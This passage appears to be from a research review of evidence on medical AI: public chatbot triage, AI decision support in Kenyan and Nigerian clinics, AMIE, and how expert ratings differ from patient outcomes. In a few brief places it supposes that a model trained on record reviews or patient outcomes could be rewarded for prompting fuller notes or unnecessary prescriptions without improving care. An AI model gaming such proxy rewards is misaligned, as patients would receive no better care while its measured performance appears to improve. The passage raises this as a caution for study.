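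The researchers counted a list as correct if its first five entries included the diagnosis that the participant said they had received from a healthcare provider. The model-led interviews were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led conversations. Accuracy did not differ significantly between interviews where the model followed the standard questions that doctors learn (78% correct) and those where it chose its own (72%).

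This supports the view that many users leave out facts they would have given if asked. It also suggests that a developer can recover some of the loss by changing who leads the conversation, without making the model more knowledgeable. But only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some of them already had it when they started chatting, so they may have known which symptoms to mention. More importantly for the comparison with Bean and colleagues, the study scored only the model's list, so it covers the loss before the model's answer but not any loss in what the person concluded from it or did next.

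Two other studies with real users also leave open whether a chatbot helps people make better decisions on their own. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studied 163 people who had health questions of their own. In a randomised comparison, participants rated a chatbot that asked for more context as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one, and they did not mind waiting several turns for an answer. The researchers did not measure whether anyone made a better decision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a system called AMIE on patients with urgent concerns at a primary care clinic. AMIE could not see their medical records, yet its possible diagnoses and care plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors. This is encouraging evidence of AMIE's ability to take a history,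 but these patients also had doctors to rely on, unlike someone deciding at home whether to call an ambulance.

Researchers have also tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product from OpenAI, but they used vignettes written by clinicians and did not involve members of the public. *CARE-Bench* reports that in this study, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

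*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined this result and found that the test's format affects the score. Newer models did 6.4 percentage points better with messages written in a patient's style than with the exam-like format. The paper points out that whoever writes such a prompt has already done the thinking that triage requires, so it does not conclude that natural conversation solves the problem. A researcher who imitates a patient's style still knows which facts belong in the message, while the participant with the gallstones scenario did not.

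None of these studies uses a newer model to repeat Bean and colleagues' full comparison, from the written case through to the user's own decision. The first part of the gap can evidently shrink when the model asks the questions. It is still unknown whether people have become better at recognising the right advice and acting on it.

### What this means for experts' ratings

These results are consistent with experts judging medical answers correctly, because the experts judged answers to different prompts from the ones users wrote. A doctor who reads the complete headache case and approves a reply that sends the patient to hospital is right, even if no user ever gets that reply.

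The trouble begins when developers treat such judgments as evidence about the whole exchange. As with the painkillers, a reward model has little reason to favour a question about when the headache started if the raters already know. Nor does an expert's vote show whether a worried reader would find the important sentence. (A later section covers attempts to train models to ask.)

Experts and members of the public may want different things from the same answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) asked five physicians and ten people without medical training to rate chatbots' replies to questions written in a patient's style. The ChatGPT replies that physicians scored higher for accuracy and completeness tended to be harder for the people without training to understand. With so few raters, this is only weak evidence, but it is consistent with clinicians' tendency to vote for longer answers.

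Users' opinions would not be a safe substitute. After Bean and colleagues' experiment, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical questions, even though they had done no better on either task.

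## Do models that do well on written cases help clinicians and their patients?

Clinicians who consult a model know which symptoms matter, can examine the patient, and are more likely to recognise bad advice. A model might therefore help them more than chatbots helped the members of the public in Bean and colleagues' experiment.

The fullest evidence comes from primary care in Kenya. Researchers there compared models with doctors on written cases, reviewed the records of clinicians who used a model at work, and then ran a randomised trial that followed patients for two weeks. The models did far better than the doctors on the written cases, and clinicians with a model kept better records, but the trial was inconclusive on whether their patients did better.

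### Written cases from Kenyan nurses

Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, used cases that 145 Kenyan nurses had written to reflect their daily work. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, answered a sample of 507. A group of 51 Kenyan doctors, just over half of them with less than a year's experience, had answered the same cases. Six Kenyan family physicians, working in pairs, then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing who had written them. These are some of the average ratings, with higher numbers always better:

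| Quality | Doctors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Follows medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Leaves out nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Would cause little harm if wrong | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Avoids irrelevant material | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

The best model, o3, also scored higher than the doctors for taking account of local culture and resources (4.86 compared with 4.33).

Mwaniki and colleagues asked the doctors to advise a nurse, as they would at work, but told each model to answer as a professor of primary healthcare. The doctors wrote by hand, and their answers had a median length of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. A doctor who expects a nurse to know the routine steps may leave them out and lose marks for it. The researchers acknowledge that the doctors' lower scores may reflect sensible decisions about limited resources instead of a lack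 of skill.

The physicians in each pair often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for the doctors' answers and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models'. It can be low when nearly every answer gets a high mark, as the models' answers did. Disagreement alone is also unlikely to explain gaps of more than a point. But the ratings cannot show whether a nurse with a patient waiting would do better with 1,000 words than with 100.

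### A model that checks the notes

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years and then complete a supervised internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes an important part of the record. The tool then shows a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for optional advice, or a red pop-up for a serious problem. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but do not have to follow it.

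Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of these clinics. Penda had randomly given the tool to half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and looked for errors. The paper gives the relative reduction in each kind of error and the number of visits needed to avoid one, from which the error rates work out at about:

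| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

The panel found a treatment error in more than half of ordinary visits. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that the unusually high error rates and the non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions in errors. Pairs of physicians who read the same record agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

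Penda's staff phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinician did not. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

### A trial that followed the patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool in a trial at 16 Penda clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed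 diagnosis. Two family physicians reviewed each possible failure.

The records improved again with the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.68 times as high for the completeness of the notes and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so an odds ratio of 1.7 would raise a 50% chance of a good rating to 63%.

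Prescribing did not detectably change. The panel judged that 46% of patients with a fever received the right antibiotic treatment without the tool and 42% with it, counting no antibiotics as right when none were needed. This comparison included only 315 patients, so it could have missed a real difference in either direction. After adjustment, spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, while the model cost $0.04 per patient.

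Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). But after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

Agweyu's team randomised clinicians, not patients, and the two groups of clinicians saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics:

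| Clinic | Patients without the tool | Patients with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 401 | 1,088 |
| Umoja 1 | 723 | 310 |
| Pipeline | 585 | 90 |
| Kawangware | 24 | 329 |

If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw comparison mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of the clinic. In this invented example, the tool reduces failures at both clinics:

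| Clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both together | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The overall result is worse with the tool only because most patients treated with it were at the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The trial's main analysis reduces the problem by giving each clinic and each clinician a separate baseline failure rate, then estimating how much the tool changes that rate.

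This is the likely explanation, but Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss the reversal or report the number of failures at each clinic. They do report that the estimated effect favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the method pulls the estimates for clinics with few failures towards the overall average.

### How the trial could miss a modest benefit

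The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, ranging from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not show that the tool has no effect. Five fewer failures per 1,000 would mean about 2,000 fewer across Penda's 400,000 annual visits.

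The uncertainty is large because there were only 196 failures, 94 of them in the group without the tool. If the tool prevented one failure in five, a group of the same size with it would have about 75, or 19 fewer. But the difference between two such counts varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 13 (the square root of 94 + 75). Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, and allowing for this as the researchers did in planning the trial raises the standard deviation to about 16. A difference usually has to be about twice the standard deviation to be statistically significant, so the trial would probably have missed this benefit. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a larger fall, from 2% to 1%.

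Serious harm was even rarer. Seventeen patients without the tool and 14 with it died or went into hospital. Researchers would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in these outcomes.

The two groups may also have been more alike than the researchers intended. Clinicians with and without the tool worked in the same clinics and could learn from one another. In the earlier study, a clinician who had the tool noticed that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". The trial also began four days after that study ended, so some clinicians in the group without the tool may already have picked up habits from using it.

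A small sample is only one reason the improvement in the records did not lead to a clear improvement for patients. Reviewers may have rewarded better notes instead of better care, clinicians may have ignored good advice, most patients may have recovered whatever the clinician did, or the model may have lacked the facts it needed.

### Better care or better notes?

AI Consult reads the record and points out what is missing, and reviewers then judge the same record. A clinician who examined a patient's chest but did not write it down would appear to have made an error. If the tool prompted the clinician to add the exam to the record, that error would disappear, although the patient's care had not changed. In the trial, clinicians could also copy parts of the model's suggestions into their notes.

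Several results from the earlier study fit this explanation. By the end, the median note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Errors of history and examination fell most, and these are the errors where a reviewer has most difficulty telling whether the clinician failed to do something or just failed to record it. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models review the records. By the models' ratings, the tool reduced treatment errors by 19–22%, compared with 13% by the physicians' ratings. The researchers suggest that this difference may be explained by Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. Here, clinicians had revised their notes to meet one language model's criteria, and another language model then graded them.

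Some of the improvement was probably real. Clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it, and the extra time was concentrated in visits where they had more feedback to deal with. Reviewers also found fewer unsuitable medicines in their records, and prescribing is part of treatment as well as record-keeping. But the trial did not confirm a change in prescribing, and its median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

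The same doubt applies if developers use reviews of records to train a model. A model that advises clinicians could earn a higher reward by getting them to write fuller notes, whether or not their patients received better care.

### Advice that clinicians did not follow

In the trial, the panel examined 1,000 outputs that had triggered red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. If the panel was right, better use of the tool might have produced a clearer benefit.

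Penda's earlier experience supports this. At first, clinicians left serious problems unresolved in 35–40% of visits, whether or not they could see the alerts. Penda then coached clinicians, showed them how they compared with their colleagues, and appointed a champion at each clinic. The rate fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool but stayed at about 40% for the others. In the first month, before this effort, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could have been due to chance. Afterwards, they were 12.7% lower. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool because it was meant to test the tool in ordinary conditions.

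Some of the obstacles came from the situation in the clinic. Penda had first planned to run the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Some clinicians also wrote their notes later, so even correct advice could arrive after the patient had collected the medicine.

In other cases, the clinician had a good reason to disagree. One clinician complained that the tool advised against injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Early versions recommended tests that the clinics did not have. Because the panel judged the clinicians' decisions afterwards, some apparently unjustified refusals may have had unrecorded reasons.

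The earlier study's safety reports describe one death in each group. The model had produced several red alerts in both cases. One patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, for whom the model recommended giving oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, which were not yet appearing reliably. The other was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician did not have the tool and could not have seen the alerts.

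### Patients who recover anyway

In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out that many conditions in primary care get better on their own. Better decisions may therefore make little difference to patients' outcomes. Penda's earlier figures suggest the same. Reviewers found treatment errors in about half the visits, but only about 4% of patients who answered the phone were not feeling better after eight days. Some errors may have been harmless, such as an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold.

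Other errors may cause harm only much later. A clinician who fails to diagnose high blood pressure may contribute to a stroke years later, which a 14-day trial would not detect. Patients' health also depends on what they can afford and whether they take their medicine.

Patients can even respond better to the wrong decision. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. The researchers attribute this to some patients feeling they needed a medicine and going elsewhere if they did not get it. If developers counted a patient who did not go elsewhere as a success, they could reward unnecessary prescriptions.

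Patient outcomes are hard to use for training models as well as for testing them. They show what happened to people, which a reviewer's rating cannot do. But when treatment fails for only one patient in 50, the outcome of a single visit is weak evidence of whether the decision was good.

### Facts that never reach the model

AI Consult depends on what the clinician types. In three of the 12 safety reports from the earlier study, it could not have prevented the problem because the record lacked the necessary details or the patient had left before care was complete. Written cases understate this limitation. A clinic cannot turn away a patient whose story is incomplete, but clinicians who screened the nurses' cases before the Kenyan comparison of models and doctors removed some for being incomplete.

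In 2024, Hager and colleagues tested models on fuller records from 2,400 real hospital cases. The models had to request examination findings and test results. They diagnosed patients less accurately than doctors did and often failed to follow guidelines.

Models have since improved greatly, but they still seem to do worst in the early stages of a case. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases that revealed the facts in stages. Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%. The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst at listing the conditions that could explain the first findings. On that task, the share of answers that were not fully correct was often above 80%.

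That failure rate reflects a strict standard, since an answer failed if it missed one condition or added a wrong one. Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings off, so the models might have done better in normal use. Because these were written cases, the results do not show how the same models would handle the hospital records that Hager's team used.

### A model that interviews the patient

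A model can obtain some of the missing facts by asking for them. Google's AMIE does this, and *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* offers the most encouraging evidence from real patients. The Lancet has since published the research, as Schaekermann (2026) reports in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

At a clinic in Boston, 100 patients had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, and 98 then saw a doctor or nurse practitioner. Eight weeks later, three physicians used the medical records to establish each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE had included that diagnosis in a list of up to seven possibilities for 88 of the 98 patients (90%) and put it first for 55 (56%).

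These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the clinic's staff received AMIE's list before the appointment. In 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the list may have influenced the clinician. However, AMIE's accuracy was also high in the 46 cases where a test confirmed the diagnosis.

Clinicians who had read the conversation found it helpful for 33 of 44 visits. Some said it let them spend less of the visit collecting facts and more of it checking them and discussing what to do. The conversations also revealed that two patients wanted to discuss something other than the reason for the visit in their records. (The researchers excluded both because one case involved pregnancy and the other mental health.)

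A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. In March 2026, the researchers reported that supervisors had clarified or corrected something three times. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats.

Physicians who read the conversations afterwards rated AMIE higher for empathy and for dealing with patients' concerns than the patients did. The patients' ratings also tended to be lower than those from actors who had played patients in earlier studies. Fewer than half of the real patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy.

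AMIE's care plans were similar in overall quality to the clinic staff's, but physicians who did not know who had written each plan rated the staff's as more practical and better value for money. The staff could examine the patient and use the medical record and AMIE's conversation with the patient. The researchers think AMIE considered a wider range of diagnoses and proposed less practical tests because it had less information. If they are right, better access to records would help, but AMIE would still be unable to examine the patient.

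The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether talking to AMIE improved anyone's health. It also excluded patients who needed emergency care. As in Kenya, the physicians who rated the plans worked from written material. The next section covers a Nigerian study that tests how closely such ratings match those of doctors who have seen the patient.

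## Do experts who saw the patient agree with experts who read the notes?

The physicians who reviewed the Kenyan records found fewer errors when clinicians had AI advice, but they had never met the patients, and a doctor who had examined those patients might have disagreed. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, collected both kinds of judgment on the same care plans at two clinics in Nigeria.

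In the study, physicians who judged plans after examining the patients (on-site evaluators) saw little or no benefit from AI advice, while academic physicians who worked from the written records of some of the same patients (retrospective reviewers) saw a clear benefit. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the result does not show that meeting the patient caused the disagreement.

### Two plans for every patient

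Both clinics are in the city of Kano. Each visit, between January and May 2025, followed the same steps:

1. A community health extension worker, who has a three-year diploma, saw the patient and wrote a note with the findings, a diagnosis and a care plan.
2. The health worker sent the note to a language model, read its advice, and revised the plan or left it alone.
3. A physician examined the patient independently, ordered tests and provided the actual treatment. Nobody carried out either of the health worker's plans.
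4. Research staff offered extra tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.
5. That evening or the next day, the physician read the test results and judged the health worker's two plans. They appeared as A and B in random order, and the physician did not know which one came after the AI's advice.

Because the same health worker wrote both plans for the same patient, differences between clinics or clinicians cannot distort the comparison as they did in the Kenyan trial.

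The physicians recorded whether each plan contained a treatment error and whether it could cause short-term or long-term harm. They also estimated how much healthy life the patient would lose by following it instead of the physician's own plan. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2025), the analysis plan registered before the trial, gives reference points for these estimates. For an adult, an unnecessary antibiotic for a viral infection of the nose or throat counts as a loss of 150 minutes, and leaving uncomplicated malaria untreated counts as a loss of nine weeks.

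Three academic physicians from Kano later reviewed the cases of 59 of the patients, with two of them judging each case. They received both of the health worker's notes, the on-site physician's note and all the test results. This is much more information than a vignette contains, and more than the Kenyan reviewers had. If meeting the patient still made a difference, it must have been because of something missing from those notes and results.

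In the trial's registry entry, Abaluck and colleagues (2026) identify the model as o1-mini, an OpenAI model from September 2024, but in the *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2025), they call it GPT-4. Current models are far more capable, so the study is better evidence about how evaluators differ than about what AI advice can now achieve.

### Many changes, little improvement

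In response to the advice, the health workers changed the tests in 33% of notes, the diagnosis in 41% and the prescriptions in 54%. They reported that the tool had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and had made an error in only 0.5%. When they left the study, however, 56% agreed that the advice contained errors. They may have reported few errors during visits because each report required them to fill in an explanation.

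The on-site physicians were much less impressed. A software fault had shown them the unassisted plan first during the opening weeks, so Abaluck and colleagues used only their later ratings, which cover about 450 patients:

| On-site physicians' judgment | Plans before AI advice | Change after advice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any treatment error | 64.2% | −0.9 |
| Could cause short-term harm | 52.4% | −1.8 |
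| Could cause long-term harm | 8.6% | −0.9 |
| Missing diagnosis | 42.6% | 0.0 |
| Missing medication | 38.3% | −2.5 |
| Incorrect or unnecessary medication | 20.8% | +0.4 |
| Missing care instructions | 41.1% | −2.2 |

Only the changes in missing medications and missing instructions were statistically significant. A drawback of the advice was that the number of tests physicians considered unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

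The main estimate is fairly precise, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 points in the share of plans with errors to a rise of about 2, so the physicians could have overlooked a small benefit but not a large one.

When they compared the two plans directly, they judged them equally harmful for 51% of patients. They judged the assisted plan less harmful for about 26% and the unassisted plan less harmful for about 23%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

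Prejudice against AI does not explain these ratings. Physicians who guessed which plan was assisted were right 58% of the time, so the blinding was imperfect. But they tended to give higher ratings to the plan they believed was assisted, and adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the results.

The effect was small partly because much of the advice led away from what the physician would do. The model made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient, and Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 compare each one with the physician's plan. About 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those brought the plans closer, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out advice a physician would have agreed with.

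### The 59 patients whom both groups judged

For the 59 patients with both kinds of review, the two groups gave these ratings:

| Judgment | Academic reviewers, before advice | Change after advice | On-site physicians, before advice | Change after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any treatment error | 63.4% | −15.8 | 93.2% | −3.6 |
| Could cause short-term harm | 50.0% | −12.5 | 90.5% | −5.0 |
| Could cause long-term harm | 20.1% | −8.4 | 47.1% | −6.5 |

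All three of the academics' changes were statistically significant, and none of the on-site physicians' were. The groups also differed on which plan would do less harm. The paper gives regression results for this question, from which the shares work out at roughly the following, if each plan came first about half the time:

| Evaluators | Assisted plan less harmful | Equal | Unassisted plan less harmful |
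|---|---|---|---|
| Academic reviewers | 41% | 44% | 15% |
| On-site physicians | 37% | 19% | 44% |

One group thus clearly favoured the assisted plans, while the other leaned slightly the opposite way.

A significant result in only one group does not prove that the groups differ. The gap between −15.8 and −3.6 is 12.2 points. If the two sets of ratings varied independently, its standard error would be about 6.5 points (the square root of 4.4² + 4.8²), so it falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. The evidence of a difference is stronger for the less-harm question, where the gap of 32.5 points is about 2.4 times its standard error. For long-term harm, the two groups saw nearly the same improvement.

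The on-site physician and the two academic reviewers agreed poorly on individual cases. Kappa between the physician and each reviewer was 0.20 and 0.29 for which plan was better overall, and agreement on short-term harm was little better than chance. But in Kenya, pairs of physicians who had read the same record agreed no better than this about whether it contained an error, so disagreement of this size can arise even when neither doctor has met the patient. Abaluck and colleagues had planned to use agreement among the academics as a benchmark, but the paper does not report it.

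### Did the laboratory tests settle the matter?

Test results do not depend on anybody's opinion of a plan, so they could in principle show which group was right. This table shows how many patients with a positive result would have gone untested under each plan:

| Condition | Positive results | Health workers missed, before advice | Health workers missed, after advice | On-site physicians missed |
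|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Anaemia | 49 | 45 | 44 | 45 |

With the advice, health workers detected one more urinary infection and one more case of anaemia, but one fewer case of malaria. In the malaria case, the advice was to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

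Among patients who turned out not to have the condition being tested for, health workers ordered 22 fewer malaria tests after the advice, but 13 more for urinary infection and 23 more for anaemia. At about 50 cents each, the extra tests may still be worthwhile. Treatment did not clearly improve. Before the advice, 7.4% of treatment decisions for the three conditions were wrong. That rate fell by 0.4 percentage points afterwards, which could have been due to chance.

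These results fit the on-site physicians' view that the advice made little difference. They also show that the physicians' own judgment was fallible, since they ordered fewer unnecessary tests than the health workers but missed more malaria. The physicians saw the test results before judging the plans, though, so they could allow for what they had missed. The tests cannot settle the physicians' disagreement with the academics, because it seems to have been mainly about high blood pressure, which none of the tests measures.

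### Giving the AI the physician's observations

If the model gave poor advice because the health workers' notes left things out, better notes should have improved it. Abaluck and colleagues tested this after the trial by combining the physician's description of the patient's symptoms and signs with the health worker's diagnosis and plan. They sent the combined note to the model with the original instructions and classified the new advice in the same way:

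| Recommendations per patient | With the health worker's observations | With the physician's observations |
|---|---|---|
| All that move the plan closer to the physician's | 1.98 | 1.99 |
| All that move it further away | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| Tests that move it closer | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tests that move it further away | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Only the advice about tests improved significantly. Even with a physician's observations, the model made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

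The experiment shows that the health workers' notes were a small part of the problem. It cannot show how much the physicians knew but did not write down. The remaining gap might come from those unrecorded facts, or from the model interpreting the same facts differently. Abaluck and colleagues could not tell which. The measure also counts any departure from the physician's plan as a change for the worse, even a useful suggestion that the physician had overlooked.

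### Was it the patient or the doctor?

The researchers chose the 59 patients because the on-site physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful, or had rated the two plans very differently. The second group could include plans that the AI seemed to have made much better and plans that it seemed to have made much worse. These would tend to cancel out in the on-site ratings, so the average for the 59 depends partly on how many of each the researchers picked. They did not use the academics' ratings to choose patients.

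The on-site physicians' ratings of all 450 patients avoid this problem and also show almost no effect. We don't have the academics' opinion of the other patients, and they might have seen a large benefit there too, or none.

The groups also had different training. The on-site physicians had at least a medical degree and an internship, while the academics had completed four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine. The academics may have known more about the future risks of a condition that was causing no trouble at the time.

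Their roles also differed. In the survey, the on-site physicians had to judge each plan by their own diagnosis and estimate the harm of following it instead of their own treatment. A doctor who has just treated a patient may be reluctant to accept that someone else's addition was an improvement, while the academics had no plan of their own to defend.

When Abaluck and colleagues read the cases, the disagreement seemed to be mainly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI often led health workers to do more about it, and the academics gave this more credit than the on-site physicians did. In one example, a health worker had planned to prescribe naproxen to a woman with a painful leg and a blood pressure of 163/107. The model advised measuring the pressure again, starting or adjusting treatment if it was still high, and being careful with naproxen, which can raise it further.

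This is hard to fault from the notes, but the on-site physicians may have had reasons to value it less. Abaluck and colleagues suggest these physicians may have thought that treating the blood pressure would not solve the problem the patient came with, was not the patient's priority, or would not work. High blood pressure usually needs treatment for years, and the researchers had warned the model in its instructions that return visits were rare. A physician who had talked to patients might have had a good idea of whether they would keep taking the tablets.

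Meeting the patient could equally have misled the physician. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a patient who looks well and is worried about her leg may seem in less danger than she is. The academics, who saw only the numbers, may have judged that danger more accurately.

A local policy may also have contributed. The model was instructed to address high blood pressure only if the patient had signs of a severe heart condition, "as it is a low priority", but it evidently did not always comply. If the on-site physicians shared this priority and the academics did not, the two groups were applying different standards. One sentence in the academics' instructions could have removed that difference, because the policy is a part of the situation that they could learn without examining a patient.

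Abaluck and colleagues acknowledged before the trial that on-site physicians know the patient best but "may also make medical errors". They therefore asked the academics to check the physicians' own plans first. The academics reported serious errors in two of the 59 cases. This makes it less likely that the on-site physicians were overlooking obvious dangers, but it doesn't rule out smaller omissions, such as leaving moderately high blood pressure for a later visit.

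### An experiment that would isolate the effect of seeing the patient

To find out what meeting the patient adds to a doctor's judgment, researchers would need the same doctors to judge plans with and without examining the patient. A doctor could not do both for one patient, because remembering the visit would affect how they later read the notes. Instead, one doctor could examine a patient while another reads the notes, and the two could swap roles for the next patient.

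For each patient, the researchers would draw two doctors at random from one pool. The first would examine the patient, while the second would read the complete record, including the first doctor's findings. Both would then compare the same two plans without knowing which one the AI had influenced. With the next patient, their roles might be reversed. Over many patients:

> effect of seeing the patient = share of votes for the assisted plan after an examination − share of votes for it after reading the record

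Since the same doctors would cast both kinds of vote, their training, strictness and attitudes to AI would largely cancel out. A third doctor should provide the treatment, so that neither judge has a plan to defend. Having two doctors in each role for some patients would also help show how much doctors disagree when they have seen the same things.

About 700 patients would be enough to give such a study an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in how much the AI appeared to reduce errors, if the ratings varied as much as those of the on-site physicians in Kano. But the study would only measure how much examining patients changes doctors' judgments. To learn whether it improves them, researchers would have to follow the patients, which could take years for high blood pressure.

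No published study appears to have done this with AI-assisted care plans. Studies of other medical judgments come closer, and their results point in different directions:

- **Rheumatology.** In *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis*, specialists' assessments of "paper patients" had a correlation of 0.90 with assessments of the equivalent real patients in person. A few standard measures describe the activity of this disease well, so paper may lose little. A high correlation can also hide a consistent shift, for example if doctors rate every patient as slightly less ill on paper.
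- **Nursing.** In *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements*, 97 nurses assessed risk from written cases and from realistic physical simulations of patients. They were significantly less accurate with the simulations. The written cases made the nurses look better than they were in a more lifelike setting, where they also had to find the facts.
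- **Dermatology.** Jiang, Flynn and colleagues (2022), in *Store-and-Forward Images in Teledermatology*, describe a Swedish study in which two dermatologists agreed on 88% of diagnoses when they saw patients in person and 68% when they saw only images. There were only 40 patients, so both figures are imprecise, and two doctors can agree and both be wrong.
- **Spine surgery.** According to *Role and impact of telemedicine in spine surgery*, surgeons changed only 4% of their surgical plans after a remote consultation, mostly because of new scans or to operate on an additional vertebral level. But a surgeon on a call can still ask questions, which a reader of notes cannot.

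Cancer care provides a natural comparison because specialists from several fields meet as a "tumour board" to recommend a treatment, often without the patient present, and the treating doctor then has to carry it out. *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance* (2026) found that doctors carry out between 64% and 96% of these recommendations. In the latest studies, the most common reason for not following them was the patient's preference. *The initiation of the second-step intradisciplinary tumor board discussion* summarises earlier research that also mentions other illnesses and missing clinical information as reasons.

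Files tend to leave out facts like these. Still, most of the board's recommendations are followed after the patient is seen, and a departure from one does not prove that the board was wrong.

Researchers still rely on experts who only read the record. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a trial of chatbots that help people prepare for an appointment, three experienced clinicians rated the chatbots' work knowing only what was in the conversation. One quality they rated was "patient alignment". They could check whether a summary matched what the patient had typed, but not whether the patient had left out their main worry.

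### Two sets of labels for one reward model

The Nigerian ratings were not training data but could have been, since each case consists of a written note and two treatment plans. Under the analysis plan of Abaluck and colleagues, evaluators also said which treatment plan they preferred overall, the kind of question developers ask. The final paper does not report the overall shares for this question, but the judgments about which plan would do less harm are a reasonable substitute.

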